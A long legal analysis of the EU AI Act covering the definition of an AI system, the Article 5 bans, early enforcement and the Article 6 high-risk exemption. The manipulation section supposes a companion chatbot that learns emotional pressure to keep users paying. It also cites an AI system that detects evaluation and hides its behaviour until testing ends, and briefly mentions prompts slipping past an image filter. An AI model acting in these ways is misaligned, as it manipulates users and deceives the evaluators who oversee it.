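Here the *x* values describe the borrower, such as their income and late payments. A person chooses the form of the equation, and a computer then finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best fit past loans. The 2021 annex clearly covered this method. The final Act covers it only if fitting the numbers in a fixed equation counts as inferring "how to generate outputs".

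The guidelines should have settled the question, but their key sentence is ambiguous. It excludes systems used to improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) treats this as an explicit statement on regression, whereas ICCL argues that regression falls outside the definition only when it helps with optimisation, and inside it when it evaluates people. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks the Commission probably meant tools for computing regressions faster. The Commission adds to the confusion in the next sentence of the guidelines by conceding that "those models have the capacity to infer", which is all that Article 3(1) requires.

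Poretschkin and Naeven tested what the narrower reading would mean in practice. They distinguish five levels of inference:

- Level 0: people write all the rules.
- Level 1: data set the numbers in a fixed equation.
- Level 2: data also select among options that people have defined.
- Level 3: data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
- Level 4: data also shape how the system represents its input, as in deep neural networks.

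Level 0 is outside the Act and levels 3 and 4 are inside, but levels 1 and 2 are unclear.

They then built two credit scorecards from the records of 150,000 borrowers, leaving out age and number of dependents for ethical reasons. For the first scorecard, a decision tree divided income and other characteristics into bands, and an algorithm chose which characteristics to use. For the second, the researchers chose the bands and characteristics by hand. Logistic regression then set the points for both. The first scorecard gives a borrower 8 points for no recent payments that were 30 to 59 days late, −13 for one and −28 for two or more. The second gives 8, −14 and −29. Given a random borrower who repaid and a random one who defaulted, the first scorecard ranks them correctly 85.2% of the time and the second 85.0%.

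The first scorecard is at level 3 and the second at level 1. On the narrower reading, the Act would therefore apply to only one of two nearly identical products, and a rejected borrower could not tell which one the bank had used. A bank could also remove its scorecard from the Act's scope by having an employee redraw the bands.

Some arguments favour leaving simple regression out of the definition. Villalobos-Quesada examined a tool that uses it to estimate a patient's risk of rheumatic disease. Researchers chose the questions, anyone can inspect the weights, and in principle a person could do the calculation by hand. She reached no firm conclusion on whether the tool is an AI system, partly because it inferred something during development but hardly does so in use. That last point would also exclude many neural networks, which stay fixed after training, and transparency is not part of the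 definition. The wider reading, which includes simple regression, fits the text better because Recital 12 refers to deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". It also fits the purpose of Annex III, which lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

The 2021 annex named expert systems, but Recital 12 of the final Act is unclear about those with hand-written rules. It includes systems that "infer from encoded knowledge" but excludes those based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) describes a system that fits both descriptions. MYCIN, a program from 1972, used rules obtained from doctors to diagnose patients from blood tests, at least as accurately as human doctors. One could argue that MYCIN infers because its software determines which rules to combine and in what order. But the same argument could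 apply to a spreadsheet, which also determines the order in which to calculate its cells.

The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but later in the same document mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Hermanns and colleagues think traditional rule-based systems are outside the Act, but that elaborate expert systems may be an exception, which courts would have to decide. They cite the legal scholar Krönke, who wants the Act to cover complex rule-based systems because these can be as opaque as machine learning.

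### Which version is the better definition?

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, a paper he later revised to cover the Commission's proposal, sets out six criteria for a legal definition. It should be neither too wide nor too narrow, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Schuett derives the ban on excessive width from the EU principle of proportionality, and precision and understandability from legal certainty. The two versions do well on different criteria:

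| Criterion | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not too wide | Poor: covers simple statistics | Better, but still covers many harmless programs |
| Not too narrow | Misses new techniques until someone lists them | May miss some credit scores and complex rule-based systems |
| Precise | Fairly good | Poor for simple methods, because of "infers" |
| Understandable | Good for developers | Doubtful, even with the guidelines |
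| Practicable | Good: check the method against the list | Weaker: may require records of how people built the system |
| Flexible | Poor without regular updates | Good |

These criteria do not matter equally, because a definition that is too narrow does more damage in this Act than one that is too wide. A harmful program that falls outside the definition escapes the high-risk duties altogether, even if its use is on the high-risk list. A definition that is too wide does limited damage, because most AI systems have almost no duties under the Act. Schuett called the term AI in the 2021 proposal an "empty shell", since the annexes on techniques and high-risk uses determined the scope in practice. A definition that is too wide can still have odd results. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, found that many tools for explaining an AI system's decisions would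 themselves have been AI systems under the draft Act.

The law firm Linklaters doubts that the grey area matters much, arguing in *EU guidance on AI systems* that the heavily regulated uses will often need technology so sophisticated that it is clearly AI. This is probably true of facial recognition, but not of credit scoring. Uncertainty also causes problems for harmless systems. Villalobos-Quesada reports that her research group has seen overly cautious readings of the definition, and practitioners who tried to classify real systems also struggled with it.

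Schuett would prefer not to use the term AI to define the scope of such laws. Legislators could instead name particular uses, techniques and capabilities, such as police facial recognition based on supervised learning. He answers the objection that courts deal with imprecise words all the time by arguing that "AI" is unusually vague and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

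An Italian lawsuit about pacemakers, which Baldini and De Benedetto analyse, illustrates this. A 2021 public tender offered 15 points for a pacemaker with algorithms to both prevent and treat a certain heart rhythm disorder, and 7 points for one with only one of the two. Microport's device responded automatically, whereas Abbott's treatment required a clinician to take control of the pacemaker from outside. The tender commission therefore gave Abbott only 7 points, and Abbott sued.

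The regional administrative court of Lombardy used the textbook definition of an algorithm as a finite sequence of clear instructions. Abbott's device had one, so the court awarded it the full 15 points. Microport appealed, and in November 2021 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, reversed the decision. It accepted the textbook definition in general but held that in a technological system such as a high-end pacemaker, "algorithm" implies automation.

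Baldini and De Benedetto prefer the second ruling because it reflects what the health service wanted to buy. They conclude that lawyers should not overrate clear-cut definitions, since judges can adapt a term to the case. But they also recommend context-specific definitions to avoid uncertainty. In Abbott's case, the judges adapted the term after the company had submitted its bid. The buyers could probably have prevented the dispute by writing "automatic" in the tender. The EU's legislators could similarly have settled the status of logistic regression by keeping two words from the Council's 2022 draft.

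## The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) combines the Act's highest fines with some of its vaguest words. It bans an AI system only if all of these conditions are met:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour.
- They do this by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently.
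- The result causes someone "significant harm", or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques and physical or psychological harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the legislators broadened the ban, which now applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) appeared two days after the ban took effect and devote about fifteen pages to this one sentence of the Act. They recommend reading all the bans narrowly because the fines are high. They also leave much to be decided case by case, as does *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

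In an invented example, a 45-year-old man who lives alone pays for an app in which a chatbot plays an affectionate partner. Whenever he opens the cancellation page, the chatbot writes that it loves him and could not bear to lose him. He keeps paying, buys extras, and spends €2,400 in a year. He knows throughout that he is talking to a machine.

### Manipulative techniques

The Act defines none of the three kinds of technique. The Commission says that subliminal techniques mainly use stimuli too brief or faint to notice, such as images flashed during a video. That is fairly clear, but the Commission's examples also include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that people overlook another. A web shop that shows the price in large type and the contract period in small type does something similar. The companion app uses no subliminal techniques, since the man reads every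 word.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are those that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend this. If a company trains a chatbot to keep users subscribed, the chatbot may learn to use emotional pressure because it works. However, the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken appropriate precautions. It does not explain how to distinguish a learned technique from an incidental one.

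Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. One careful reader will say that the chatbot does this when it makes a false statement about its feelings to keep a customer. Another will answer that the man knows he has paid for a fiction, like someone who cries at a film. The first reader can reply that, under Recital 29, a technique that people recognise but cannot resist can still be manipulative.

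Ordinary errors by a chatbot usually do not count as deception if the provider has warned users and installed safeguards. The European Commission does count a system as deceptive if it detects when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. This example fits the ban's other conditions poorly because the people deceived are the testers. An authority would have to show which decision they would otherwise have made, such as keeping the product off the market.

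### Distorted behaviour

A company that wrote the cancellation messages itself clearly had the objective of influencing customers, but if the messages emerged from training, an authority will probably have to rely on their effect. The Commission considers it enough that a system can distort behaviour, even if nobody has yet changed a decision. It takes this standard from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling.

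But that directive expressly covers practices that are "likely to" distort behaviour. In Article 5(1)(a), "reasonably likely" refers only to the harm. A court could therefore reject the Commission's reading and require proof that the messages changed what people did.

Such proof is possible for a group but difficult for one person. Suppose the company tests the messages on some of its customers. Of every 100 who open the cancellation page, 40 cancel if they see no message and 25 cancel if they see one. The messages thus keep 15 customers who would have left. But 75 customers stay, and nobody can tell which 15 of them stayed because of the messages. If the messages cause nobody to cancel, the chance that they changed this man's decision is 15 in 75, or 20%. The Act also protects "a group of persons", which helps, but the authority still needs the company's test data.

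It must then decide whether the messages "appreciably" impair people's judgement. The Commission explains this as a "substantially reduced ability" to decide, but also as an effect beyond "minor or negligible impacts". An effect that is more than minor but less than substantial would meet the second explanation and not the first.

The word "informed" is harder to interpret. The man knows the price, the alternatives and how to cancel, and the messages affect his willpower but not his knowledge. A literal reader can therefore conclude that his decision is fully informed. A reader who looks at the ban's purpose, which is to protect free choice, will find the distinction between willpower and knowledge artificial. The Commission favours this second reading, since it counts coercion as a form of distortion.

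The outcome also depends on whose judgement authorities consider. As in consumer law, this should normally be the average member of the group that the system targets, but it may be a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. For example, an average user of companion apps may find a chatbot's declaration of love much harder to ignore than an average adult would.

### Significant harm

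The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission lists factors for judging whether it is significant, such as its severity, duration and reversibility, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. It derives these factors by analogy from other EU law, citing two nature-conservation cases, one of which concerned cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count, while serious injury and encouragement to self-harm are clearly significant.

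The guidelines set no monetary threshold for significant harm. The man's €2,400 is a tenth of a net income of €24,000 but trivial for a rich customer. It is also unclear whether small losses spread over many people count. If an app extracts €10 each from a million users, the €10 million total and the number of victims suggest significant harm. But the Commission also wants the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", and a €10 loss doesn't meet that test.

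Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first app makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour, which illustrates the harm that the ban targets. The second uses human-like features to keep users engaged but is legal because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. These examples help a provider only if it already knows whether its app is harmful.

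Whether harm counts as likely depends partly on whether the provider could have foreseen it and took precautions. The Commission accepts that a provider may not be able to foresee a user becoming depressed because of events in their private life. But the provider of a companion app can foresee that many of its customers are lonely.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that harmfully exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so an authority would have an easier case if the customer were 15, or 85 and confused. Loneliness alone does not count as such a vulnerability, because the Commission regards it as something anyone can experience.

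### Is the ban too narrow to use?

Critics argue that so many conditions make the ban nearly unusable. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to the proposed ban in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), partly because harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count. The final text is wider in several respects, but it requires harm to be "significant", a word the proposal did not use. An authority must prove all four conditions, and the company holds much of the evidence.

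The usual reply is that a ban with such high fines must not catch ordinary persuasion. Charities show pictures of hungry children, and doctors frighten smokers with pictures of diseased lungs. Both appeal to emotion to change what people do. Recital 29 therefore protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising. The Commission adds that persuasion is transparent and respects people's autonomy, while manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

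This reply justifies having a threshold, but not leaving it so unclear. The Commission's test would also misclassify some persuasion if authorities took it literally. It describes persuasion as "aligning interests and benefits for both parties", but plenty of honest advertising sells people things they do not need.

Calling the ban "nearly unusable" still goes too far, because a chatbot that presses users to harm themselves could meet every condition with little dispute. The ban is weakest against commercial pressure like that in companion apps, where a provider can plausibly contest every condition. Consumer law covers part of this gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has no threshold of significant harm, so the man may have a better case under it than under the AI Act.

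### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An authority mainly has to establish what the system detects and where it is used, without proving harm or a changed decision. The legislators settled the question of harm in advance because they doubted the science behind such systems and because employees and students can hardly refuse them.

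The European Commission can therefore give much more definite examples. It is legal to use software to count a newsreader's smiles, but not to infer from them that the newsreader is happy. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'. A system that warns a sleepy lorry driver does not count as emotion recognition, because tiredness is a physical state.

Even here, the guidelines change the ban's scope in ways its wording does not obviously support. The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention such data, and the Commission takes the limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Under this reading, an employer may infer anger from what employees write but not from how they type. The Commission also allows emotion recognition for staff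 training if the results never reach the personnel department and do not affect the employment relationship. The Act contains no exception for training, so an employer who relies on this one takes a risk.

The medical and safety exception also has borderline cases. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and excludes general monitoring of well-being. A system that looks for burnout or depression at work remains illegal, even though depression is an illness. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer may measure the stress of people who handle dangerous machines or chemicals if stress creates a specific danger, but may not use the results to judge their performance. How dangerous the machine must be is a matter of degree. Most employers will never face that question, but every provider accused of manipulation has to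 argue about "appreciably" and "significant".

### Intimate images and child abuse material

The newest ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban, but the Council and the Parliament each added a version, and the final text sets out the circumstances in more detail than either. In member states' comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Ireland supported the idea but asked for "careful and appropriate drafting" to avoid unintended consequences.

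The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the 2026 amendment, bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. For child abuse material, it uses the definition in a 2011 directive. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts, excludes cartoonish images, and explains that a credible depiction of a person counts as realistic even in an unrealistic setting. The ban covers removing more clothing from an existing nude photograph but not brightening it. With this much detail, the recital fills almost a whole page of the Official Journal.

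| | Manipulation | Emotion recognition | Intimate images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on people's decisions | Must be appreciable | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Harm | Must be significant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Provider's precautions | May count in its favour | Irrelevant | Decisive if the system has another purpose |
| Main open terms | "materially", "appreciably", "significant" | "medical or safety reasons" | "reasonably foreseeable", "reasonable and adequate" |

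The wording is clearest for apps made to undress people in photographs. Providers break the law by selling them, and deployers break it by using any AI system for this purpose. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, called this an "outright ban" on such apps in a Parliament statement.

For a general image generator, the ban resembles a duty of care. A provider without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards violates the ban only if the forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Suppose a cleverly worded request gets past the filter once in 200 attempts. A patient user can reproduce the result in an evening, but the provider can argue that its filter works 99.5% of the time. The provider has the weaker case under the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" such images, but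 the stronger one under Recital 12, where it can be enough to "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

The 2026 ban defines the forbidden result much more precisely than the manipulation ban does, but it is hardly clearer about how much a provider must do to prevent that result. The comparison is also a little unfair to the drafters of Article 5(1)(a), because manipulation has no outward sign comparable to the presence of certain body parts in an image.

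### Enforcement so far

Enforcement of Article 5 is at an early stage. The AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By then, the first eight bans had applied for eighteen months.

In September, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first checks on banned AI practices, in sectors including telemarketing. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the rules' first enforcement test, which suggests that Article 5 cases had attracted little attention. It is unclear whether any authority has fined a company under Article 5 or whether any court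 has interpreted it.

Some cases may end without clarifying the law. Under the 2026 amendment, a company under the AI Office's supervision can offer commitments, such as removing emotional messages from its cancellation page. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case without deciding whether the company broke the ban. It must publish the decision, so other companies would learn which commitments it accepted. They might still not know what "appreciably" means.

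## Which systems count as high-risk: Article 6 and its exemption

Anyone who sells AI for hiring, lending, schools or medical devices has to know whether the product is high-risk. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk either through product-safety law or because its use is listed in Annex III. Only the listed uses can qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3).

The legislators expected Article 6 to need explaining and told the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, three and a half months late. The part on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages. Comments were open until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted a final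 version. The Commission points out that even a final version would not be binding. The draft is also partly out of date, because it quotes a definition of a safety component that the 2026 amendment replaced a few weeks after the consultation closed.

### Products and safety components

A system counts as high-risk through product law if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product must need a third-party conformity assessment, which is an independent safety check before sale.

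A system is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The provider largely controls the result of the first test, because it depends on the purpose stated in the instructions and sales material. The second test depends on how the product works, whatever the provider intended.

The European Commission uses gas appliances to illustrate what counts as a safety component. Software that makes a household boiler burn gas more efficiently has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire. Software that only learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill.

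The European Parliament and Council have written into Article 3(14) that a component has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. This makes binding almost the same definition that appears in the Commission's draft guidance. The first test is therefore fairly clear, but the second is still vague because nobody has fixed how likely an accident must be. The Commission includes systems whose failure "could" endanger someone but excludes merely theoretical possibilities, while the new Article 6(1b) covers systems whose failure "would" endanger someone. Most real faults fall between a theoretical danger and a certain one.

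The amendment may also have unintentionally changed how the Act treats property damage. Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) exempt functions such as performance optimisation unless a failure would endanger "health and safety", but the definition of a safety component also covers danger to property. A program that optimises an industrial boiler, and whose failure could destroy an unstaffed plant but injure no one, is therefore a safety component under the definition but perhaps not under the new paragraphs.

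The second condition, third-party assessment, also leaves a gap. Some laws let manufacturers avoid the independent body if they follow harmonised standards in full. A toy maker that does this could argue that its talking doll is not "required" to undergo a third-party assessment and so cannot be high-risk. The Commission rejects this argument on the grounds that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not decide how risky its product is. It can cite a recital to the same effect in the EU's new toy safety regulation. The 2026 amendment also supports the Commission's position. The new Article 43(3) lets makers of some high-risk products keep the option of assessing themselves, which would make no sense if using that option meant the product was no longer high-risk.

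Two other changes are clearer. Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the condition if it needs an independent check only because of other risks, such as radio interference. Machinery has also moved to Section B of Annex I. Article 6 still classifies the systems in that section, but hardly any of the Act's other duties apply to them directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A camera system that stops a factory robot when someone walks too close will still be high-risk, but most of its maker's duties will be in machinery law.

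### Listed uses and the intended purpose

Annex III lists uses, and most entries begin with "intended to be used". Point 4(a), for example, covers systems intended to be used for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. Whether a system falls under such an entry depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider's own material, from the technical documentation to the advertising, is the evidence of that purpose.

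A company can therefore classify its product before selling it, without predicting what every customer will do, but the provider's choice of words also affects the result. The European Commission tries to prevent abuse by interpreting the intended purpose strictly for systems that have many uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing contradict the exclusion.

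A recruiter can paste fifty CVs into a general chatbot advertised for "any task at work" and ask for the best five. On the Commission's reading, the chatbot is high-risk unless its provider rules out such uses clearly and everywhere. The Article 6(3) exemption would not apply, because ranking applicants means evaluating people.

The argument for the Commission's reading is that a provider should not be able to advertise a tool for everything and then deny responsibility for the obvious uses. But the reading fits the text of the Act poorly. The Act distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", whereas the Commission uses foreseeability to decide what the provider intended. The reading is also hard to reconcile with Article 25, which turns a deployer into a provider if the deployer gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose it did not have before. The legislators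 evidently assumed that many general-purpose systems would start outside the high-risk class. If the Commission keeps its position, most providers will probably add exclusions to all their material, and responsibility will pass to customers who ignore them.

Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. A program that ranks applicants falls under point 4(a) even if a recruiter reads every application afterwards. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into modules that seem harmless separately, because the European Commission assesses modules with a joint high-risk purpose as one system. It treats AI agents that work together the same way.

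The list itself is unclear in places. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies. The Commission explains that sole traders are natural persons in their business dealings too. But in its first example, it says that a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if the score uses only business data. Such an owner has no separate company to borrow the money and is personally liable for the loan, so a bank that relied on the example would be taking a risk.

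### How the exemption works

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The article then lists four conditions, any one of which is enough:

| Condition | Exempt, according to the Commission | Not exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
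| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing officials' past eligibility checks | Suggesting outcomes in live cases |
| (d) A task preparatory to an assessment | Pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the case |

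According to the Commission, a system that fulfils one of the conditions needs "no separate or independent assessment" of whether its risk is insignificant. A provider might at first read Article 6 as requiring it to show both. But the Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly and in light of the general test of insignificant risk, so that a system that materially influences decisions does not qualify for the exemption.

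The Commission also considers the list of four conditions exhaustive. A program that grades applicants for an afternoon job handing out leaflets is high-risk, however little depends on the result, because grading people fits none of them. This makes the exemption more predictable than the words "significant risk" alone would, but it also means the high-risk rules cover some systems that hardly matter.

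The conditions have borderline cases too. Under (b), an improvement should not change the legal or economic position of the people concerned. But a system might flag a contradiction in an official's decision to refuse housing benefit, leading the official to reconsider and grant the benefit. The system did what the Commission's example of an exempt system does, yet the applicant's position changed. One could reply that the official made the change, but that reasoning would also exempt a system that proposes the opposite decision and leaves the official to sign it.

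Condition (c) allows the system more influence, since it may lead someone to revise a finished assessment if there is "proper human review". The Commission wants this review to be "meaningful and comprehensive". Just clicking "confirm" does not qualify, but the wording does not specify how long an official must spend on a file.

A system that performs profiling is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. The Act uses the definition in the EU's data protection regulation, under which profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction. The rule protects staff as well as applicants. Software that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies can be exempt under condition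 (c), but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

"Profiling" has unclear cases too, but it is much more definite than "significant". Excluding systems that profile people also removes most of the dangerous systems from the exemption, since their danger comes from scoring people.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no authority has to approve that decision in advance. The provider must write down its assessment before selling the system. According to the Commission, the assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, name the condition that applies, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to an authority that asks for it.

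The 2026 amendment left the four conditions and the profiling rule unchanged but shortened the database entry. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems. The European Parliament and Council refused, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, they removed from the entry the member states where the system is available and the short summary of why it is not high-risk. A journalist or trade union can therefore find out that a recruitment tool relies on, for example, condition (a), but can no longer read why its provider thinks that condition applies. The summary probably required less work than any other safeguard in the procedure, since the provider has to write the full assessment anyway.

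### How the exemption came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption, so every system with a listed use was high-risk. Businesses objected that this would cover tools with no real influence on anyone's life, and both the Parliament and the Council looked for a way to exempt such tools.

In December 2022 the Council proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament's version of June 2023 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk". It defined that term by the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the effects and by how many people they could reach. Under that version, a provider that considered its system harmless would have had to notify the national authority, which could object within three months.

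In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, called on the legislators to close what they considered a dangerous loophole and return to the 2021 approach. They objected that developers would have both the power to declare their own products harmless and an interest in doing so, and that authorities would lack the staff to correct them. They also feared legal uncertainty, because two companies could classify similar products differently.

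The negotiators meanwhile moved towards a list of conditions. In October the Parliament's own legal service criticised this plan in an opinion, which the news site Euractiv reported on and described as damning. The lawyers thought that the conditions left too much to providers' judgement, and that this harmed legal certainty and fitted poorly with the Act's aim of controlling risky systems.

The political agreement of December 2023 nevertheless kept the conditions. It dropped the notification procedure and the definition of significant risk, but the ban on exempting systems that profile people became part of the final text. That text is more concrete than the Parliament's version about which tasks are harmless, but weaker on supervision. The Parliament's procedure would have added to the authorities' workload, because they would have had to read every notification, including those for simple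 tasks such as sending calendar invitations.

### Can providers excuse themselves?

The critics describe the procedure accurately. A provider can declare its system exempt, register it and start selling it the same day. Authorities can check afterwards, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake gets a chance to correct it first.

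Whether this deters anyone depends on how often authorities check. In an invented example, a small firm with a turnover of €10 million would have to spend €100,000 to comply with the high-risk duties. The maximum fine is 3% of its turnover, or €300,000. If the firm falsely claims the exemption and is caught, it pays the fine and still has to comply, at a total cost of €400,000. On average, a false claim therefore costs less than complying as long as the chance of discovery is below one in four. Real fines will often be lower than the maximum, which makes a false claim more attractive, although a firm that is caught may also lose customers.

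But the charge is less accurate about which systems can escape high-risk status. Under the profiling rule, the provider of a program that scores job applicants, pupils or borrowers has no plausible case for an exemption. Providers would have to break a fairly clear rule to do what critics fear most, which is to declare harmful systems harmless. The danger is greater for uses listed in Annex III that do not involve evaluating people, such as helping judges research and interpret the law. A program that picks out and summarises the five judgments most relevant to a case falls somewhere between listing the relevant statutes, which is preparatory, and recommending a verdict, which is not. The provider makes the first decision about whether such a program is exempt.

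Defenders of the exemption have good examples. Under the 2021 proposal, a program that schedules job interviews might have needed the same risk management as one that decides who is invited. The Commission's draft exempts interview schedulers, programs that check whether a lawyer is a member of the bar, and programs that write a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications. Applying the full duties to these tools would make hardly anyone safer.

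Legislators could instead have excluded such tools by wording Annex III more tightly, and the draft shows that it is not obvious which of them the list covers. The Commission considers software that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording to be outside point 4(a). It considers software that sends applicants a personalised email confirming receipt to be covered but exempt. The email tool's provider must therefore document an assessment and register the product in an EU database, while the wording tool's provider need do neither. Yet the wording tool probably affects recruitment more, because the wording of an advertisement can influence who applies.

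The draft makes classification easier for companies whose product resembles one of its examples. For other companies, it often replaces one vague term with another. To decide whether a system's risk is "significant", a provider must ask whether the system "materially" influences a decision, "meaningfully" conditions access to jobs or "appreciably" influences the process. This matters because people who tried to classify real systems had already left many undecided.

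### A tool that learns to rank

Suppose that a software house sells a program to a supermarket chain that receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs as cashiers. The first version reads CVs in any format and copies the names, schools and previous jobs into standard fields. Later versions do more:

| Version | What the program does | Likely status under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Puts CVs into standard fields | Exempt |
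| 2 | Lets recruiters search the fields | Exempt, if it only finds words |
| 3 | Lists applicants who match the recruiter's criteria | Probably high-risk |
| 4 | Scores applicants and shows the top 20 | High-risk |

Version 1 falls under point 4(a) because it processes job applications, but it does not assess the applicants. The European Commission's draft exempts an almost identical example. It describes the work as a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but then cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. Both may well apply, since organising CVs comes before the assessment. The slip matters because the provider has to name the right condition in its own paperwork.

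Version 1 can still harm applicants. If it fails to recognise foreign school certificates in 2% of the 1,000 CVs, 20 applicants will appear to have no qualifications, and a recruiter who relies on the fields will not invite them. The Commission assumes that organising CVs has no material effect on selection, but this is true only as long as the program works and someone still opens the original documents.

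Versions 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart. The exempt program in the Commission's example stores CVs in a database "that can be searched by recruiters". In another example, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience or technical skills and receive a shortlist of matching people. The Commission considers that program high-risk, without any exemption. But a recruiter who searches the first database for "cashier" and "two years" also enters criteria and receives a list. Perhaps the difference is that the second program interprets the CVs, so that it counts a year behind a bakery counter as relevant experience, but the Commission does not say so. Ordinary search engines also put the best matches at the top, and the draft elsewhere denies condition (a) to systems that rank their input, so a cautious provider would show search results in alphabetical order.

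Version 4 is clearly high-risk, because it evaluates people's suitability for work, which is profiling, and its ranking influences the decision. This is true even though recruiters can overrule the ranking. If the software house releases the update after the high-risk duties take effect on 2 December 2027, it must meet all of them before the release. It cannot keep the exemption for the old module and sell the ranking as an extra, because the two modules serve one purpose.

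The supermarket could also build the ranking itself by connecting version 1 to a general chatbot and asking for the best 20 applicants. If neither product was high-risk before, the supermarket has probably changed the intended purpose of an AI system and become a provider under Article 25, with all the duties of one. The software house would then have to hand over documentation and give technical help, unless it had clearly specified that its program must not become part of a high-risk system. A personnel manager could set this up in an afternoon without realising that the company had become the provider of a high-risk AI system.

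## What happened when people sorted real AI systems

Invented examples can show where the Act's wording is open to interpretation, but not how often the problem comes up. Several research teams have tried to find out by sorting real AI systems into the Act's risk classes. Three of their studies provide an unclear share, the percentage of systems that the assessors could not place in a class. It ranges from 4% to 40%, and most of that difference has little to do with the law.

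An unclear share also turns the proportion of high-risk systems into a range. Suppose assessors sort 100 systems and find 20 high-risk, 50 not high-risk and 30 unclear. Then at least 20% and at most 50% are high-risk. In general, if *h* of *n* systems are high-risk and *u* are unclear, the share of high-risk systems lies between

*h* / *n* and (*h* + *u*) / *n*

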